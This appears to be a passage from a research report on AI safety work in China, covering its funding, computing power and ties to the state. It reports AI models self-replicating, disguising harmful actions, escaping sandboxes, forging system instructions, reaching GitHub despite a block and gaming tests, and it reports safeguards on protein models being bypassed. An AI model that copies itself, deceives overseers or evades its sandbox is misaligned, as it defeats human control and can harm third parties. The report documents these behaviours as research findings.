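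*Have Frontier AI Systems Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line?*, a more careful review on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the models copied themselves and finds it plausible that they crossed a red line, but argues that there are several kinds of self-replication with different levels of risk. Human approval also matters under the Beijing red line on replication, and the researchers had asked for the copies. The study is good evidence of what the models could do, but provides little evidence of what they would do on their own.

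Later measurements vary widely:

- Fudan's own follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), found the ability in 11 of 32 systems and noted that it grew with general capability.
- *RepliBench* split the problem into 86 tasks, such as obtaining money and computing power. Five frontier models completed many of them but posed no credible threat of replicating on their own, though they were improving quickly.
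- *SOCK* (2025) counted 26 successes in 40 combinations of model and task, or 65%.
- *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports full success in 15% of attempts for GPT-5.4, 14% for Claude Opus 4.5, 6% for Claude Opus 4, and none for GPT-5 or GPT-5.1.

Much of this variation probably comes from different definitions of success. *SOCK* counts even a copy on the same machine, while a model that must first break into another computer faces a much harder task. A claim that AI "can self-replicate" means little unless it specifies where the copy ends up and how much help the model had. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested 21 models on a separate question, whether they copy themselves when nobody has asked them to.

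Yang Min's team has since moved from single experiments to a system that creates them. In AutoControl Arena (2026), ordinary code runs the parts of a test that must stay consistent, such as files and databases, while a language model makes up the dialogue and other details. This makes realistic tests much cheaper to produce. The team found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate.

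Fudan also has a strong interest in content and values. It worked with Shanghai AI Laboratory to develop FLAMES, a benchmark that tests whether a model's values match those its designers want. The University of Cologne's *AI for China's Courts* (2026) presents FLAMES as one of many competing Chinese safety benchmarks, which universities and state laboratories often develop together.

Cao Yixin, a young researcher at Fudan, doubts that more benchmarks will be enough. At a forum in September 2026, he compared a model's abilities to a continuous surface that tests touch at only a few points. He warned that self-improving models could adapt to those points and score higher without becoming safer elsewhere, according to Yicai's *从“说错话”到“做错事”，AI安全焦点正在转移* (2026).

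### Shanghai Jiao Tong

Shanghai Jiao Tong University has a less distinct safety programme. It is unconfirmed whether one professor leads its work on frontier risks, and the papers found are joint projects. The most relevant is SafeProtein (2025), written with Peking University, Zhejiang University, Stanford and Princeton. SafeProtein used 429 known toxins and virus proteins to test AI models that design proteins, and got past the models' safeguards in up to 70% of attempts. This is one of the clearer Chinese results on biological risk, a subject missing from Shanghai AI Laboratory's latest risk report. The tests covered only what the models produced on a computer, so they don't establish that anyone could make a working toxin from the output.

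Shanghai Jiao Tong and Nanjing University were also the two universities that worked with CAICT on the OpenClaw flaw.

Other prominent figures at Shanghai Jiao Tong concentrate on applications. Song Haitao heads its AI research institute and is one of two Chinese members of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. His background is mainly in industrial AI and robot standards. Gao Yue, an associate professor, told the September forum that robots can't yet build other robots and are doing well if they can walk steadily and carry a glass of water. He considers self-driving cars the more urgent safety problem for now.

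### Grants, labour and joint posts

The funders of these groups are mostly unconfirmed. Ji and colleagues name none, and no grant from the National Natural Science Foundation of China or any other funder has been found for any of the main papers.

The best information on costs comes from Safe RLHF, a paper by Dai and colleagues. They hired a data company, which screened about 200 candidates and kept 70. These workers earned between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour, about twice the local average or a little more. The researchers checked at least 10% of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels. Safe RLHF calls the financial costs of this kind of research "substantial". Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 grants for basic research were worth 500,000 yuan each (about $70,000) in their first phase. One such grant would pay all 70 workers for only 14 to 18 eight-hour days,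 not counting the data company's charges.

Junior researchers probably do most of the technical work. *Language Models Resist Alignment* has five equal first authors, and *Safe RLHF* has four. The papers don't give their positions, but this pattern is common in groups that rely on students. ChinaTalk describes doctoral study in AI safety as underfunded and permanent jobs as very scarce, so graduates who care about the subject usually take other work. A group therefore risks losing its most experienced people every few years, often to companies that build AI.

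Foreign charities can't easily fill the funding gap. Under a 2016 law, a foreign non-profit has to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and public security authorities oversee the system. Domestic donors give some money to scientific research, but China has no equivalent of the large Western foundations that fund AI safety.

Some professors also hold posts at state laboratories. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives the example of Huang Tiejun, of Peking University and BAAI. Such posts could give a university group access to a laboratory's chips and engineers. They also make it hard to tell which institution deserves credit for a paper or which one funded it.

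Since April 2026, research ethics rules from the industry ministry and nine other bodies have required universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they begin. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The reviews could catch dangerous experiments early, but they could also slow safety research, since a test of self-replication or toxin design might itself look high-risk.

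### Chips and company partners

Computing power limits what a university group can study. For its main trials, the Fudan team used a machine with eight Nvidia A100 chips, which were introduced in 2020. That was enough to run a model with 70 billion parameters, but far too little to train one. According to the Fudan paper, Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama model on more than 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, eight chips each sustaining 100 trillion operations a second would need about 250 years to do that training.

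Much of this research uses Llama and Qwen, partly because open-weight models let a group fine-tune a model, examine its internals and repeat an experiment without paying for pre-training. But a group that depends on them can't easily study the strongest closed models or change how a large model is pre-trained.

Companies could supply resources that the universities lack. Tsinghua has worked with Tencent, 01.AI and Ant Group, and Renmin University and Zhejiang University have written about safety with Alibaba. Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications worked with China Mobile on a 2026 study of how agents behave when they can complete a task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the ten models tested misbehaved in more than 65% of cases, and greater reasoning ability did not reduce the misbehavior.

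What the companies contributed to these projects is unconfirmed, as is whether they could block an unwelcome result. Some published findings from the projects are unflattering, which suggests that partnership does not always prevent criticism. A study that named a partner's own product as unsafe would be stronger evidence of this.

### Selling safety tests

A researcher who wants to keep working on safety can also start a company. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a growing market where some vendors help AI developers through the government's registration process and larger firms offer broader safety services. There are many potential customers, with more than 6,000 companies on the government's list of approved providers. The 2026 ethics rules may add to them, because institutions can pay outside centres to do their reviews.

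Fangcun AI, the Beijing group that tested DeepSeek's model in October 2026, is the clearest example of Tsinghua researchers doing such work outside the university. It is unconfirmed which research groups its members came from, whether Tsinghua owns a share, and whether Fangcun earns money from testing. The DeepSeek test was unpaid, so it is evidence of technical ability but not of a working business.

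Developers may not pay for the most important tests. They have an obvious reason to pay for help with the mandatory government review, but much less commercial reason to pay for tests of whether their model would resist being shut down, particularly if the results might become public. Early funding is also hard to get. At the September forum, Ding Wujun of the Bank of Shanghai said the bank considers whether a technology raises productivity, who will pay for it, and who will keep paying. He thought very early university projects were the most short of money.

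## How much money and computing power goes to safety research

China publishes no national figure for spending on AI safety research. Grant notices often omit the amount, and *anquan* ("safety" or "security") in their titles may refer to censorship or hacking. Based on the number of papers Chinese researchers produce, published work on frontier safety probably costs between $8 million and $90 million a year. The range is wide because it depends on guesses about staff time and wages.

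### National grants

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main funder of basic research, will back nearly 70,000 projects in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026). One of its programmes, on "explainable and general" AI, seems useful for safety because researchers who understand how a model reaches its answers are more likely to notice deception.

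None of the eleven topics in the programme's 2026 guide is about alignment or frontier risks. They include fusion reactors, aircraft engines, quantum physics and the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. The closest is a project on "world models", which predict how an AI system's surroundings will change. It includes work on safe decisions by robots, but one of its main targets is that simulated objects should rarely break the laws of physics. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) set out priorities ranging from large generative models and brain-inspired AI to applications in health and materials science.

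Applicants to the 2026 programme also need a senior academic title, which rules out postdoctoral researchers and students. Junior researchers who want to pursue an idea have to persuade a professor to lead the project.

Two other NSFC programmes do mention safety. A special programme on generative AI lists "safety alignment" as one of six layers of research. Its description of the problem focuses on the safety of model outputs, so much of the money may go to content control. A call from November 2024 lists "reliable and controllable" governance and safety as one of three strands. These two programmes are the best evidence that national grants fund alignment research, but the grant amounts and recipients are unconfirmed.

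The central government also runs a "major project" on new-generation AI, whose aims include world-leading technology and wider use of AI in the economy and national defence. The project office invited applications between 23 June and 17 July 2026. The accompanying guide describes six tasks and up to 43 projects. Three of the projects, or 7%, are listed under "safe and trustworthy" services, and all three are competing attempts at the same task.

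That task is to build tools that catch scientific hallucinations, such as invented references and experiments that nobody could carry out. In the guide, "alignment" means agreement with scientific mechanisms, not with people's intentions. The task overlaps somewhat with frontier safety, because the tools should also detect attacks through outside software that an AI agent uses. Shanghai AI Laboratory found in its tests that most agents were vulnerable to malicious code. Still, a team could meet all the task's main targets without studying loss of control or weapons.

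The funding rules are another obstacle, because applicants must bring at least four yuan from elsewhere for every yuan from the central government. A project with 5 million yuan of central money would need at least 20 million more. Companies that supply the extra money should normally provide cash, and they can't use money from other government projects. These rules suit products that companies want to sell, but they are a poor fit for research into whether models resist being shut down, which few companies have a commercial reason to fund.

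Some of the major project's money may go to Shanghai AI Laboratory. The guide does not name the lead institution, but the project office has Shanghai telephone numbers, and the guide describes a computing platform with nearly the same name as the one the laboratory and its partners launched in March 2026. If the laboratory is the lead institution, the project could account for part of the laboratory's unknown central funding, but the laboratory's safety budget would remain largely unknown.

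### Cybersecurity, local money and compliance

Other *anquan* money has even less to do with severe risks from AI. For example, a national cybersecurity project studies how to keep electricity and police systems running during a cyberattack by another state. One target is to restore more than 10 terabytes of data within 30 minutes. This work could limit the damage from an AI-assisted attack, but it does not make AI models safer.

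Local governments also run smaller programmes, such as Shanghai's 500,000-yuan grants for research on large models. Hunan province's 2026 research guide lists the "built-in safety" of large models alongside many other topics, such as new model designs and AI for science. The amount either place spends on frontier safety is unconfirmed.

Some cities also issue *compute vouchers*, subsidies that cover part of what a company or research group pays to rent computing power. No known scheme reserves vouchers for safety research, but a safety group might qualify for an ordinary one.

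The table lists the main programmes. NSFC's amounts cover direct costs only.

| Programme | Date of call | Amount | Part for safety | Part for frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC: explainable and general AI | 2026 | 22–30 million yuan over three years: about five grants of 2 million and four of 3–5 million | No dedicated topic | None apparent |
| NSFC: data science and AI | November 2024 | Unconfirmed | One of three strands | Unconfirmed |
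| NSFC: generative AI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | One of six research layers | Unconfirmed |
| National major project on AI | June 2026 | Unconfirmed | Three of up to 43 projects | None apparent, apart from attacks on agents |
| National major project on cybersecurity | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Mainly cyber defence | None apparent |
| Hunan research programme | 2026 | Unconfirmed | One item in a list | Unconfirmed |

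According to its 2025 guide, NSFC's information science department planned to fund six major projects that year, each worth up to 15 million yuan. A grant of that size would be worth at least half as much as the whole 2026 programme on explainable AI. The foundation could therefore afford a large national grant for alignment if it chose to offer one.

Private companies also spend money on *anquan*, mostly because regulators require it. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan says the tests companies must complete before releasing a model are burdensome and take many staff hours. He says the "overwhelming majority" of that time goes to political and social content. A national total that included this work could be large but include very little research on severe risks.

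### Counting papers

Concordia AI's database provides the only national measure of safety research output. It excludes content security, so more research on censorship would not raise the total, but some papers, such as those on jailbreaks, are hard to classify.

| Period | Papers per month |
|---|---|
| Six months to May 2024 | Nearly 15 |
| April 2023 to November 2025, average | About 22 |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
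| April 2026 | 57 |

The last two figures come from Concordia AI's July 2026 report on the state of AI safety in China, as cited in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The increase between them is 58% over ten months. Monthly counts are noisy because researchers often publish in bursts around conference deadlines. If papers appeared independently and at random, the difference of 21 between the two months would be about 2.2 standard deviations. The growth is probably real, but 58% is a rough estimate.

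The July report also identifies 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. At its share of one paper in ten, Shanghai AI Laboratory would have produced about six papers in April 2026. Neither figure measures funding. A professor with two students and an open-weight model can produce as many papers as a much more expensive team that tests frontier models.

### A rough national estimate

The paper counts allow a rough estimate of the cost. If output rose steadily from June 2025 to April 2026, researchers were producing about 550 papers a year. If each paper took one to three years of one person's work, and each year of work cost 100,000 to 400,000 yuan, including supervision and computing power, the total would be 55–660 million yuan a year, or about $8–90 million. With two years of work per paper at 200,000 yuan a year, it would be 220 million yuan, or about $30 million.

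The assumptions about time and cost are guesses, and better information could move the total outside this range. The estimate includes papers by companies and the work of foreign co-authors, so it does not measure government spending. But it leaves out most unpublished work, such as private tests of new models and CAICT's assessments.

It is still more informative than adding up grants with "safety" in the title, because universities presumably pay for much of this research through professors' salaries, student stipends and general research budgets. The government can therefore support a safety paper without having decided to fund AI safety specifically.

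Concordia AI says its 15 October 2026 brief covers safety funding, and that brief is the most promising source for a better figure.

### Why private donors add little

Independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money", Nick Corvino wrote in an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk. In the United States and Britain, charitable foundations pay for much of the safety research done outside companies and governments. China has 539 billionaires worth a combined $2.2 trillion, according to Forbes figures cited in ChinaTalk, so one or two of them could finance a large field.

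The law is part of the reason. China's charitable sector grew quickly after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, but corruption scandals damaged public trust. The 2016 Charity Law required charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. It encourages donations to causes the state already considers useful, such as schools and hospitals. The law also places charity under the leadership of the Communist Party, a provision that ChinaTalk attributes to the 2016 law and EconoTimes to a 2023 amendment.

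The Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, limits foreign donors. Those without a registered office in China can fund only temporary projects and must send the money through a Chinese partner's bank account. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that within a few years of the law, many Chinese non-profits had gone from getting 80–90% of their funding from abroad to getting 80–90% from Chinese sources. Corvino thinks Beijing would be unlikely to allow large foreign donations for AI safety even if it fully accepted the case for reducing the risks.

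Domestic donors have much less to offer. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, while American charities received $557 billion, about 27 times as much. Differences in wealth explain only part of the gap, since American billionaires have only about four times as much total wealth as Chinese billionaires.

Companies supplied 77% of Chinese giving in 2023 and individuals 22%, while companies supplied only 7% of American giving. A wealthy individual can support an unpopular idea for years without having to justify it to shareholders or officials. Chinese companies have less freedom to do so, and the ones that know most about AI safety also build AI. An independent group that depended on their donations would have trouble publishing unfavorable findings about their models.

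Tsinghua University's Institute for Philanthropy and Yishan Data, a Chinese data organisation, estimate that donations for scientific research came to 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion) in 2023. The published categories do not show how much of this went to AI safety. Even 1% would be about $20 million, enough to change the field considerably, so a small shift in donors' interests could matter more than a reform of the charity laws.

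### Comparison with Britain and Western donors

Singer and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of £50 million a year, or $67 million at about $1.34 to the pound. That falls within the estimated range for all published frontier safety research in China. NSFC's explainable AI programme gets 7–10 million yuan a year, about 2% as much as the British institute.

The British figure covers one government body that tests models, while the Chinese estimate covers hundreds of papers by universities, state laboratories and companies. China's total spending could match Britain's even if China had no team able to do the British institute's job.

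Lower wages also reduce the cost of research in China, but only the part spent on staff. Suppose a British institute spent half its £50 million on staff and half on computing power and equipment. If Chinese staff cost a third as much and everything else cost the same, the same work would cost about £33 million in China. Advanced chips are scarce there, so computing power may well cost more, which would reduce the savings.

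Corvino estimates that Western philanthropists give $250–600 million a year to AI safety and expects the total to pass $1 billion next year. He bases the forecast on the wealth that stock market listings of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI would create. His current estimate is between three and 75 times the estimate for China, and this range is so wide mostly because little is known about Chinese spending.

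The two estimates also measure different things. Corvino's covers donations but excludes what Western governments and AI companies spend on safety, so total Western spending must be higher. The estimate for China includes research funded by the state and by companies if it leads to a paper. Neither includes most of the unpublished work inside AI companies. This work may be growing in China, since Concordia AI reports that ByteDance had set up a new safety department by mid-October 2026.

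Western donors can pay young researchers to spend years on a question that neither a government nor a company considers important. Corvino thinks state-led systems are inevitably more hierarchical and make this harder. Chinese researchers could still catch up on established topics, but unfamiliar risks may get less attention until officials or senior professors take an interest.

### Chips and export controls

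Graylin and colleagues write that Chinese developers are short of computing power, rely on Nvidia hardware outside China, and bear the cost of adapting models to Chinese chips.

Two American policy moves in 2026 could make it easier for China to buy foreign chips but harder to produce its own. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that Trump had announced China could buy certain chips, according to a note by Fudan University. Meanwhile, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to tighten American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment.

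A chip shortage affects safety research even if no rule mentions safety research, because it increases competition for chips inside a laboratory and raises the price of renting them outside.

Switching to Chinese chips also takes time, because researchers around the world have written much of their software for Nvidia hardware, and moving it can mean rewriting and retesting code. The Chinese government wants researchers in China to switch. In its November 2024 call, NSFC encourages applicants to check their results on Chinese hardware and software, and the results of the national major project are meant to promote Chinese technology.

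One task in that project is to write software that runs on at least three kinds of Chinese chips, with changes to less than 5% of the core code when it moves from one to another. This suggests that adapting code to different chips still takes a lot of work. A large laboratory can give that work to specialist engineers, but in a university group the same students may have to adapt the code and run the safety experiments. The work would have some benefit for safety, because researchers could test models on the hardware that Chinese users will rely on.

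### What a safety experiment costs in computing time

Fudan University's self-replication study used a machine with eight Nvidia A100 chips. The length of its 20 trials is unconfirmed, but even if each had occupied the whole machine for a day, the total would have been 20 × 24 × 8 = 3,840 *accelerator-hours* (one accelerator-hour is one chip working for one hour).

Peking University's work on elasticity shows how much the computing power needed for safety research depends on the question. If a group fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, the training would take 2.1 × 10¹⁷ operations by the usual rule of thumb. A chip that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would finish in 35 minutes.

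Testing elasticity from the start of pre-training takes far more computing power and was too expensive for Ji and colleagues. Pre-training the same model on 2 trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10²² operations, or about 233,000 accelerator-hours. The table compares the three experiments on machines of different sizes. The largest machine has 8,192 chips, like a system from the Chinese company Huawei that Graylin and colleagues describe.

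| Experiment | Accelerator-hours | Time on 8 chips | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 8,192 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a small model once | 0.6 | 4 minutes | Negligible | Negligible |
| Self-replication trials, at one day each | 3,840 | 20 days | 4 hours | 28 minutes |
| Pre-training the small model | 233,000 | 3.3 years | 10 days | 28 hours |

These times assume that all the chips are equally fast and that the work divides perfectly among them. Real experiments would take longer, and Huawei's chips may perform differently from Nvidia's.

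At an assumed price of 10 yuan per accelerator-hour, the self-replication trials would cost about 38,000 yuan, well within one of Shanghai's 500,000-yuan grants. Pre-training the small model would cost 2.3 million yuan, more than one of NSFC's 2-million-yuan grants, and a proper study would have to train several models to compare them. University groups can therefore do much useful research on finished models, but they have to leave it to others to study how pre-training affects safety.

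Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state laboratory, is in a better position. It has trained much larger models than the one in this example, so it could almost certainly pre-train a small one for a safety experiment. It is unconfirmed whether its safety researchers could get 1,000 chips for ten days.

### Calls for a minimum share

No Chinese government funder or company is known to have adopted either of the minimum shares for safety research proposed in March 2024. The signatories of the Beijing statement wanted at least a third of AI research budgets, and Zhang Hongjiang proposed at least 10% or 15%. The commitments that Chinese companies signed that December set no level of spending. Three of the 43 projects in the 2026 call for the national major project on AI are on safety, and all three concern scientific hallucinations. A minimum of a third would mean about 15 safety projects, and a minimum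 of 10% would mean five.

Companies and laboratories could also easily meet a fixed share by relabelling other work as safety research. A company could count its political-content testing, or a laboratory could count work that makes a model better at following instructions. Funders would have to define which risks qualify and require audited accounts. They would also need to count computing time, because a safety team with a third of the money but no access to chips could not run the experiments that need the most computing power.

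## How closely the institutions are tied to China's national AI drive

The rules that steer research money towards products and Chinese chips follow from Chinese leaders' goals for AI. The leaders set out these goals between July 2024 and July 2026 in a party decision, a Politburo session, two plans and a speech. Together these describe the *national AI drive*, the state's effort to develop AI, spread it through the economy and stop depending on other countries for it. They also cover safety, usually at less length.

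### What the leaders asked for

In July 2024 the party's Central Committee adopted the Third Plenum decision, a long programme of reforms. In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) summarised Xi Jinping's remarks.

"AI Plus" is a government initiative to use AI in every industry, first announced in 2024 and expanded in an August 2025 policy document. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports the initiative's headline target. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 followed in March 2026, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) goes through all 30 of the plan's references to AI. In July 2026, Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai (*Keynote speech by Chinese President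 Xi Jinping*, 2026).

| Document | What it asks of AI development | What it asks of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Better policies for "strategic industries", including AI | "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | "win superiority in the field of AI" | "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response" |
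| AI Plus, 2024–2025 | AI in 90% of the economy by 2030 | Wording unconfirmed |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | Self-reliance in chips and software; "exploring pathways towards AGI development" | "full AI lifecycle risk management" |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | "technological innovation, industrial development and scenario-based application" | "ensure that AI is always under human control" |

The Third Plenum decision treats AI as three separate policy problems. It groups the AI industry with aviation, new materials and quantum technology. It covers generative AI in an article on managing the internet and online public opinion, and AI safety in an article that also covers workplace accidents, food, drugs and biosecurity. The decision calls for all its reforms to be finished by 2029. It promises a mechanism to guarantee more funding for "industries of the future" but commits no money to AI safety.

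At the Politburo session, Xi spent most of his speech on development. He wanted China to master advanced chips and basic software, and he listed ways for the state to help, including tax policy, government procurement and education. He also called for "autonomously controllable" AI hardware and software, which here means that China controls the supply. Only one paragraph of Xinhua's summary deals with risks.

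The 90% target for AI Plus is hard to interpret because a share of the economy could mean a share of companies, workers or output. A company that uses a chatbot to answer e-mails might also count as much as one that has automated a factory. Whatever the measure, the target rewards officials for adoption, and there is no known comparable numerical target for safety.

The five-year plan reclassified AI from a field of advanced science to a tool for raising productivity. Many of its phrases come almost word for word from the AI Plus document. Its mention of AGI is the first in a major national policy document since a brief reference at a Politburo meeting in 2023, but the Chinese term can also mean "general artificial intelligence", which sounds less dramatic. Concordia AI reads the plan's phrase "exploring pathways" as cautious, since it doesn't commit China to a date or a method.

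Concordia AI also says that AI safety has entered a five-year plan for the first time, although it acknowledges that the previous plan briefly mentioned innovation in AI safety technology. The new plan covers the subject in much more detail, but its only specific examples of risk are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Concordia AI considers the lack of specifics sensible in a document that has to last five years. That is fair, but it also means a local official could carry out the safety provisions without considering biological weapons or loss of control.

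When the plan was released, ministers also spoke of both economic growth and safety. The head of the National Development and Reform Commission expected AI-related industries to produce more than 10 trillion yuan of output by 2030. In its annual report, his agency also called for faster work on a framework to prevent AI safety risks. The industry minister said he wanted to "especially emphasize" safety and said that AI must remain under people's control.

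Xi's 2026 speech gave safety a more prominent place, making it the second of his four main points, ahead of culture and global governance. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS found an explicit reference to loss of control in the Chinese text, Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. The safety passage in the official English version refers to "abuses and malicious use" and to human control, but not explicitly to loss of control.

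In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Arcesati is still unsure whether China's leaders worry about alignment as safety researchers understand it. An essay in the party's leading theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, used a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgment and power. A government could pursue that goal by limiting how much people rely on AI, without funding research into deceptive models.

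Monitoring, early warning and emergency response appear together in the Politburo summary, the five-year plan and Xi's speech, which suggests a settled policy. These measures would help officials notice a dangerous system and respond to it, but they don't require developers to show that a model is safe before training it or to stop development at a set level of capability.

### How the drive reaches the laboratories

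Under what China's leaders call the "whole-of-nation" system, the state picks a technological problem and brings companies, universities and laboratories together to work on it. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes how this worked for large AI models up to early 2024.

New-type R&D institutions are supposed to produce breakthroughs and connect research with the market. One example is Peng Cheng Lab, which the governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen founded in 2018. It leads a national computing grid with Huawei that is meant to distribute computing power as a public utility distributes electricity. Huawei also used the lab's computers to develop its PanGu language models. A vice premier later visited the lab, which MERICS takes as a sign of its growing importance.

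Shanghai AI Laboratory received a more direct assignment in July 2023, when the government chose Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and three other companies to develop national standards for large language models under the laboratory's leadership. The laboratory was also building its own large models at the time. Three years later, its director, Zhou Bowen, became chair of TC260's new AI safety group.

City governments also run their own AI programs. Under Beijing's AGI partnership plan, selected companies and laboratories pool resources. The city opens some public data for training models and expects capable companies to share their computing power. Whether BAAI has a formal role in the plan is unconfirmed. MERICS notes that state direction may clash with competition, because a company has little reason to share chips it needs with its rivals.

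### The institutions compared

The table compares the institutions on five tests of how close they are to the state and its AI drive. "Not established" means the question is open, so the institution may still have the task or link.

| Institution | Who appoints the head | Public share of its money | Tasks from national plans or ministries | Work on AI capabilities | Military or security-service links |
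|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; the city is a funder | Leading work on national standards for large models | Intern models | Not established |
| BAAI | Unconfirmed | Most or all | Original research and "indigenous innovation" under the 2018 Zhiyuan Plan | Wu Dao and Emu models | Alleged by the US government; BAAI denies it |
| CnAISDA | No director announced as of 2025 | No budget of its own known | Not established | None of its own | One member, CCID, has a military-industry arm |
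| CAICT | Presumably the industry ministry | Unconfirmed | Testing and policy research for the ministry | No large models known | Not established |
| TC260 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | AI safety standards | None | A police research institute supplies one vice-chair of its AI group |
| Beijing-AISI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed; backed by the city | Not established | None known | Not established |
| University groups | Presumably the university | Mostly unconfirmed | Not established | Varies by group | Not established |

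The institutions differ most clearly in whether they do capability work. Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI build large models, so they share directly in the drive's success. CAICT serves the industry and TC260 writes rules under a regulator, so their stake in the drive is different. Beijing-AISI seems the least involved, but so little is known about its funding and tasks that this could easily be wrong.

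The evidence on appointments is surprisingly poor. Whoever chooses a laboratory's director can influence its priorities for years without sending a single instruction.

CCID says that part of its work is providing testing services to the military industry and helping to develop products of "military-civilian innovation", according to Singer and colleagues. This is weak evidence that CnAISDA has a military purpose, because CCID does little work on AI. CCID's military work could still make some foreign governments reluctant to share sensitive test methods with the network.

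Peng Cheng Lab has closer military links than the Shanghai laboratory or BAAI, and it is not one of CnAISDA's eight members. Yet its director, Gao Wen, co-wrote the 2021 paper on how very capable AI might escape human control, so work for the military evidently doesn't rule out concern about that risk.

### Access to power

One view is that safety research benefits from being close to the state. Academics are one of the main ways new policy ideas reach officials in China, and they often advise senior party leaders. Singer and colleagues think the experts behind CnAISDA may have influenced Xi's thinking. Researchers outside this system might have more freedom but no one in government who listens to them.

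Zhou's position is the best example of these ties, because he can turn his laboratory's findings into standards that every Chinese developer may have to meet. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo in April 2025, immediately before Xi called for early warning and emergency response, and the same words then entered the five-year plan. Xinhua doesn't report what Zheng recommended, so the phrase could have come from him or already been in Xi's draft.

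In June 2025 Singer and colleagues proposed judging the experts' influence by whether top leaders engaged seriously with frontier safety at the World AI Conference the next month, and whether concrete commitments followed. Companies made vague promises at that conference. A year later Xi himself attended and made human control a central theme of his speech. The leaders' interest has clearly grown, but binding requirements for the most capable models have developed more slowly.

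Another explanation doesn't depend on the experts. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, wrote in the same forum as Arcesati that Chinese officials treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind the frontier. Now that these models are approaching it, Beijing has its own reasons to look responsible abroad. On this account, leaders would eventually have started talking about loss of control regardless of who chaired the standards committee.

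Access can also limit what a laboratory recommends, because a director who wants to keep writing standards has a reason to make recommendations that officials and companies will accept. This worry is plausible, but no known document records Zhou or anyone else dropping a proposal for this reason.

### Party goals

Others think closeness to the state limits what researchers can do. Alex Colville, writing for China Media Project, argues that the party's wish to use AI as a source of national strength creates "serious constraints on individual Chinese enterprises and scientists". The party's goals have shaped some of the institutions' tests, as the political categories in BAAI's FlagEval show.

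The best evidence of limits on publishing comes from companies. Colville, now at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reports that Z.ai, the developer also known as Zhipu, published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found. The company said the list included only flaws that were already public. It later removed the list and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Chinese rules govern how researchers and companies disclose such flaws, and rules from 2025 require them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but do not require them to tell the public.

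Outsiders might therefore never learn about an attack in China like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July 2026. The United States also has no comprehensive federal duty of public disclosure, but Hugging Face told the public about the attack before OpenAI did. Colville thinks disclosure by victims is less reliable in China because both the developer and the victim report to the authorities.

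Chinese companies have nevertheless published some embarrassing details. DeepSeek reported that a model tried to forge official system instructions, brought down internal systems, and reached the code-sharing site GitHub although the developers had blocked its access. Alibaba published a test in which its Qwen3.8 tried to leave a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to look for answers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was even more likely to try. Alibaba didn't measure whether the attempts succeeded.

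These papers, along with Fudan University's work on self-replication, make it hard to argue that loss of control is a forbidden subject. Newly discovered software flaws and incidents that harm outsiders seem to be more sensitive. The evidence is incomplete because nobody can count the studies that researchers decided not to start, or wrote but never submitted.

### Money and careers

The shortage of independent funding and permanent jobs suggests a simpler explanation than political pressure. If robotics offers a grant and a career, a young researcher might choose it over research on deceptive models without any warning from a party official.

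The national grant programmes support this view, since they offer little funding for work on alignment or frontier risks. University research also supports it, since it is strongest in areas where experiments are cheap.

Money and politics are hard to separate. Five-year plans influence budgets and officials' incentives, so a shortage of safety grants is partly a result of the party's goals. A large grant for alignment research would help show which matters more. It should soon produce more research if money is the main obstacle, but the extra papers would avoid unflattering subjects, such as incidents at major Chinese companies, if political limits matter more.

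The evidence suggests that money and careers are the main limits on ordinary alignment research. Researchers already publish on deception and resistance to shutdown, and their output has grown quickly. The rules on incidents and software flaws are an obstacle that more funding would not remove. Access to leaders probably matters most for standards, where Zhou's role is documented, and has had less visible effect on funding for safety research.

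### September 2026: the call to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on American developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing their work so that safeguards and regulators could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for moderation. The Trump administration rejected the idea, partly on the grounds that China wasn't slowing down.

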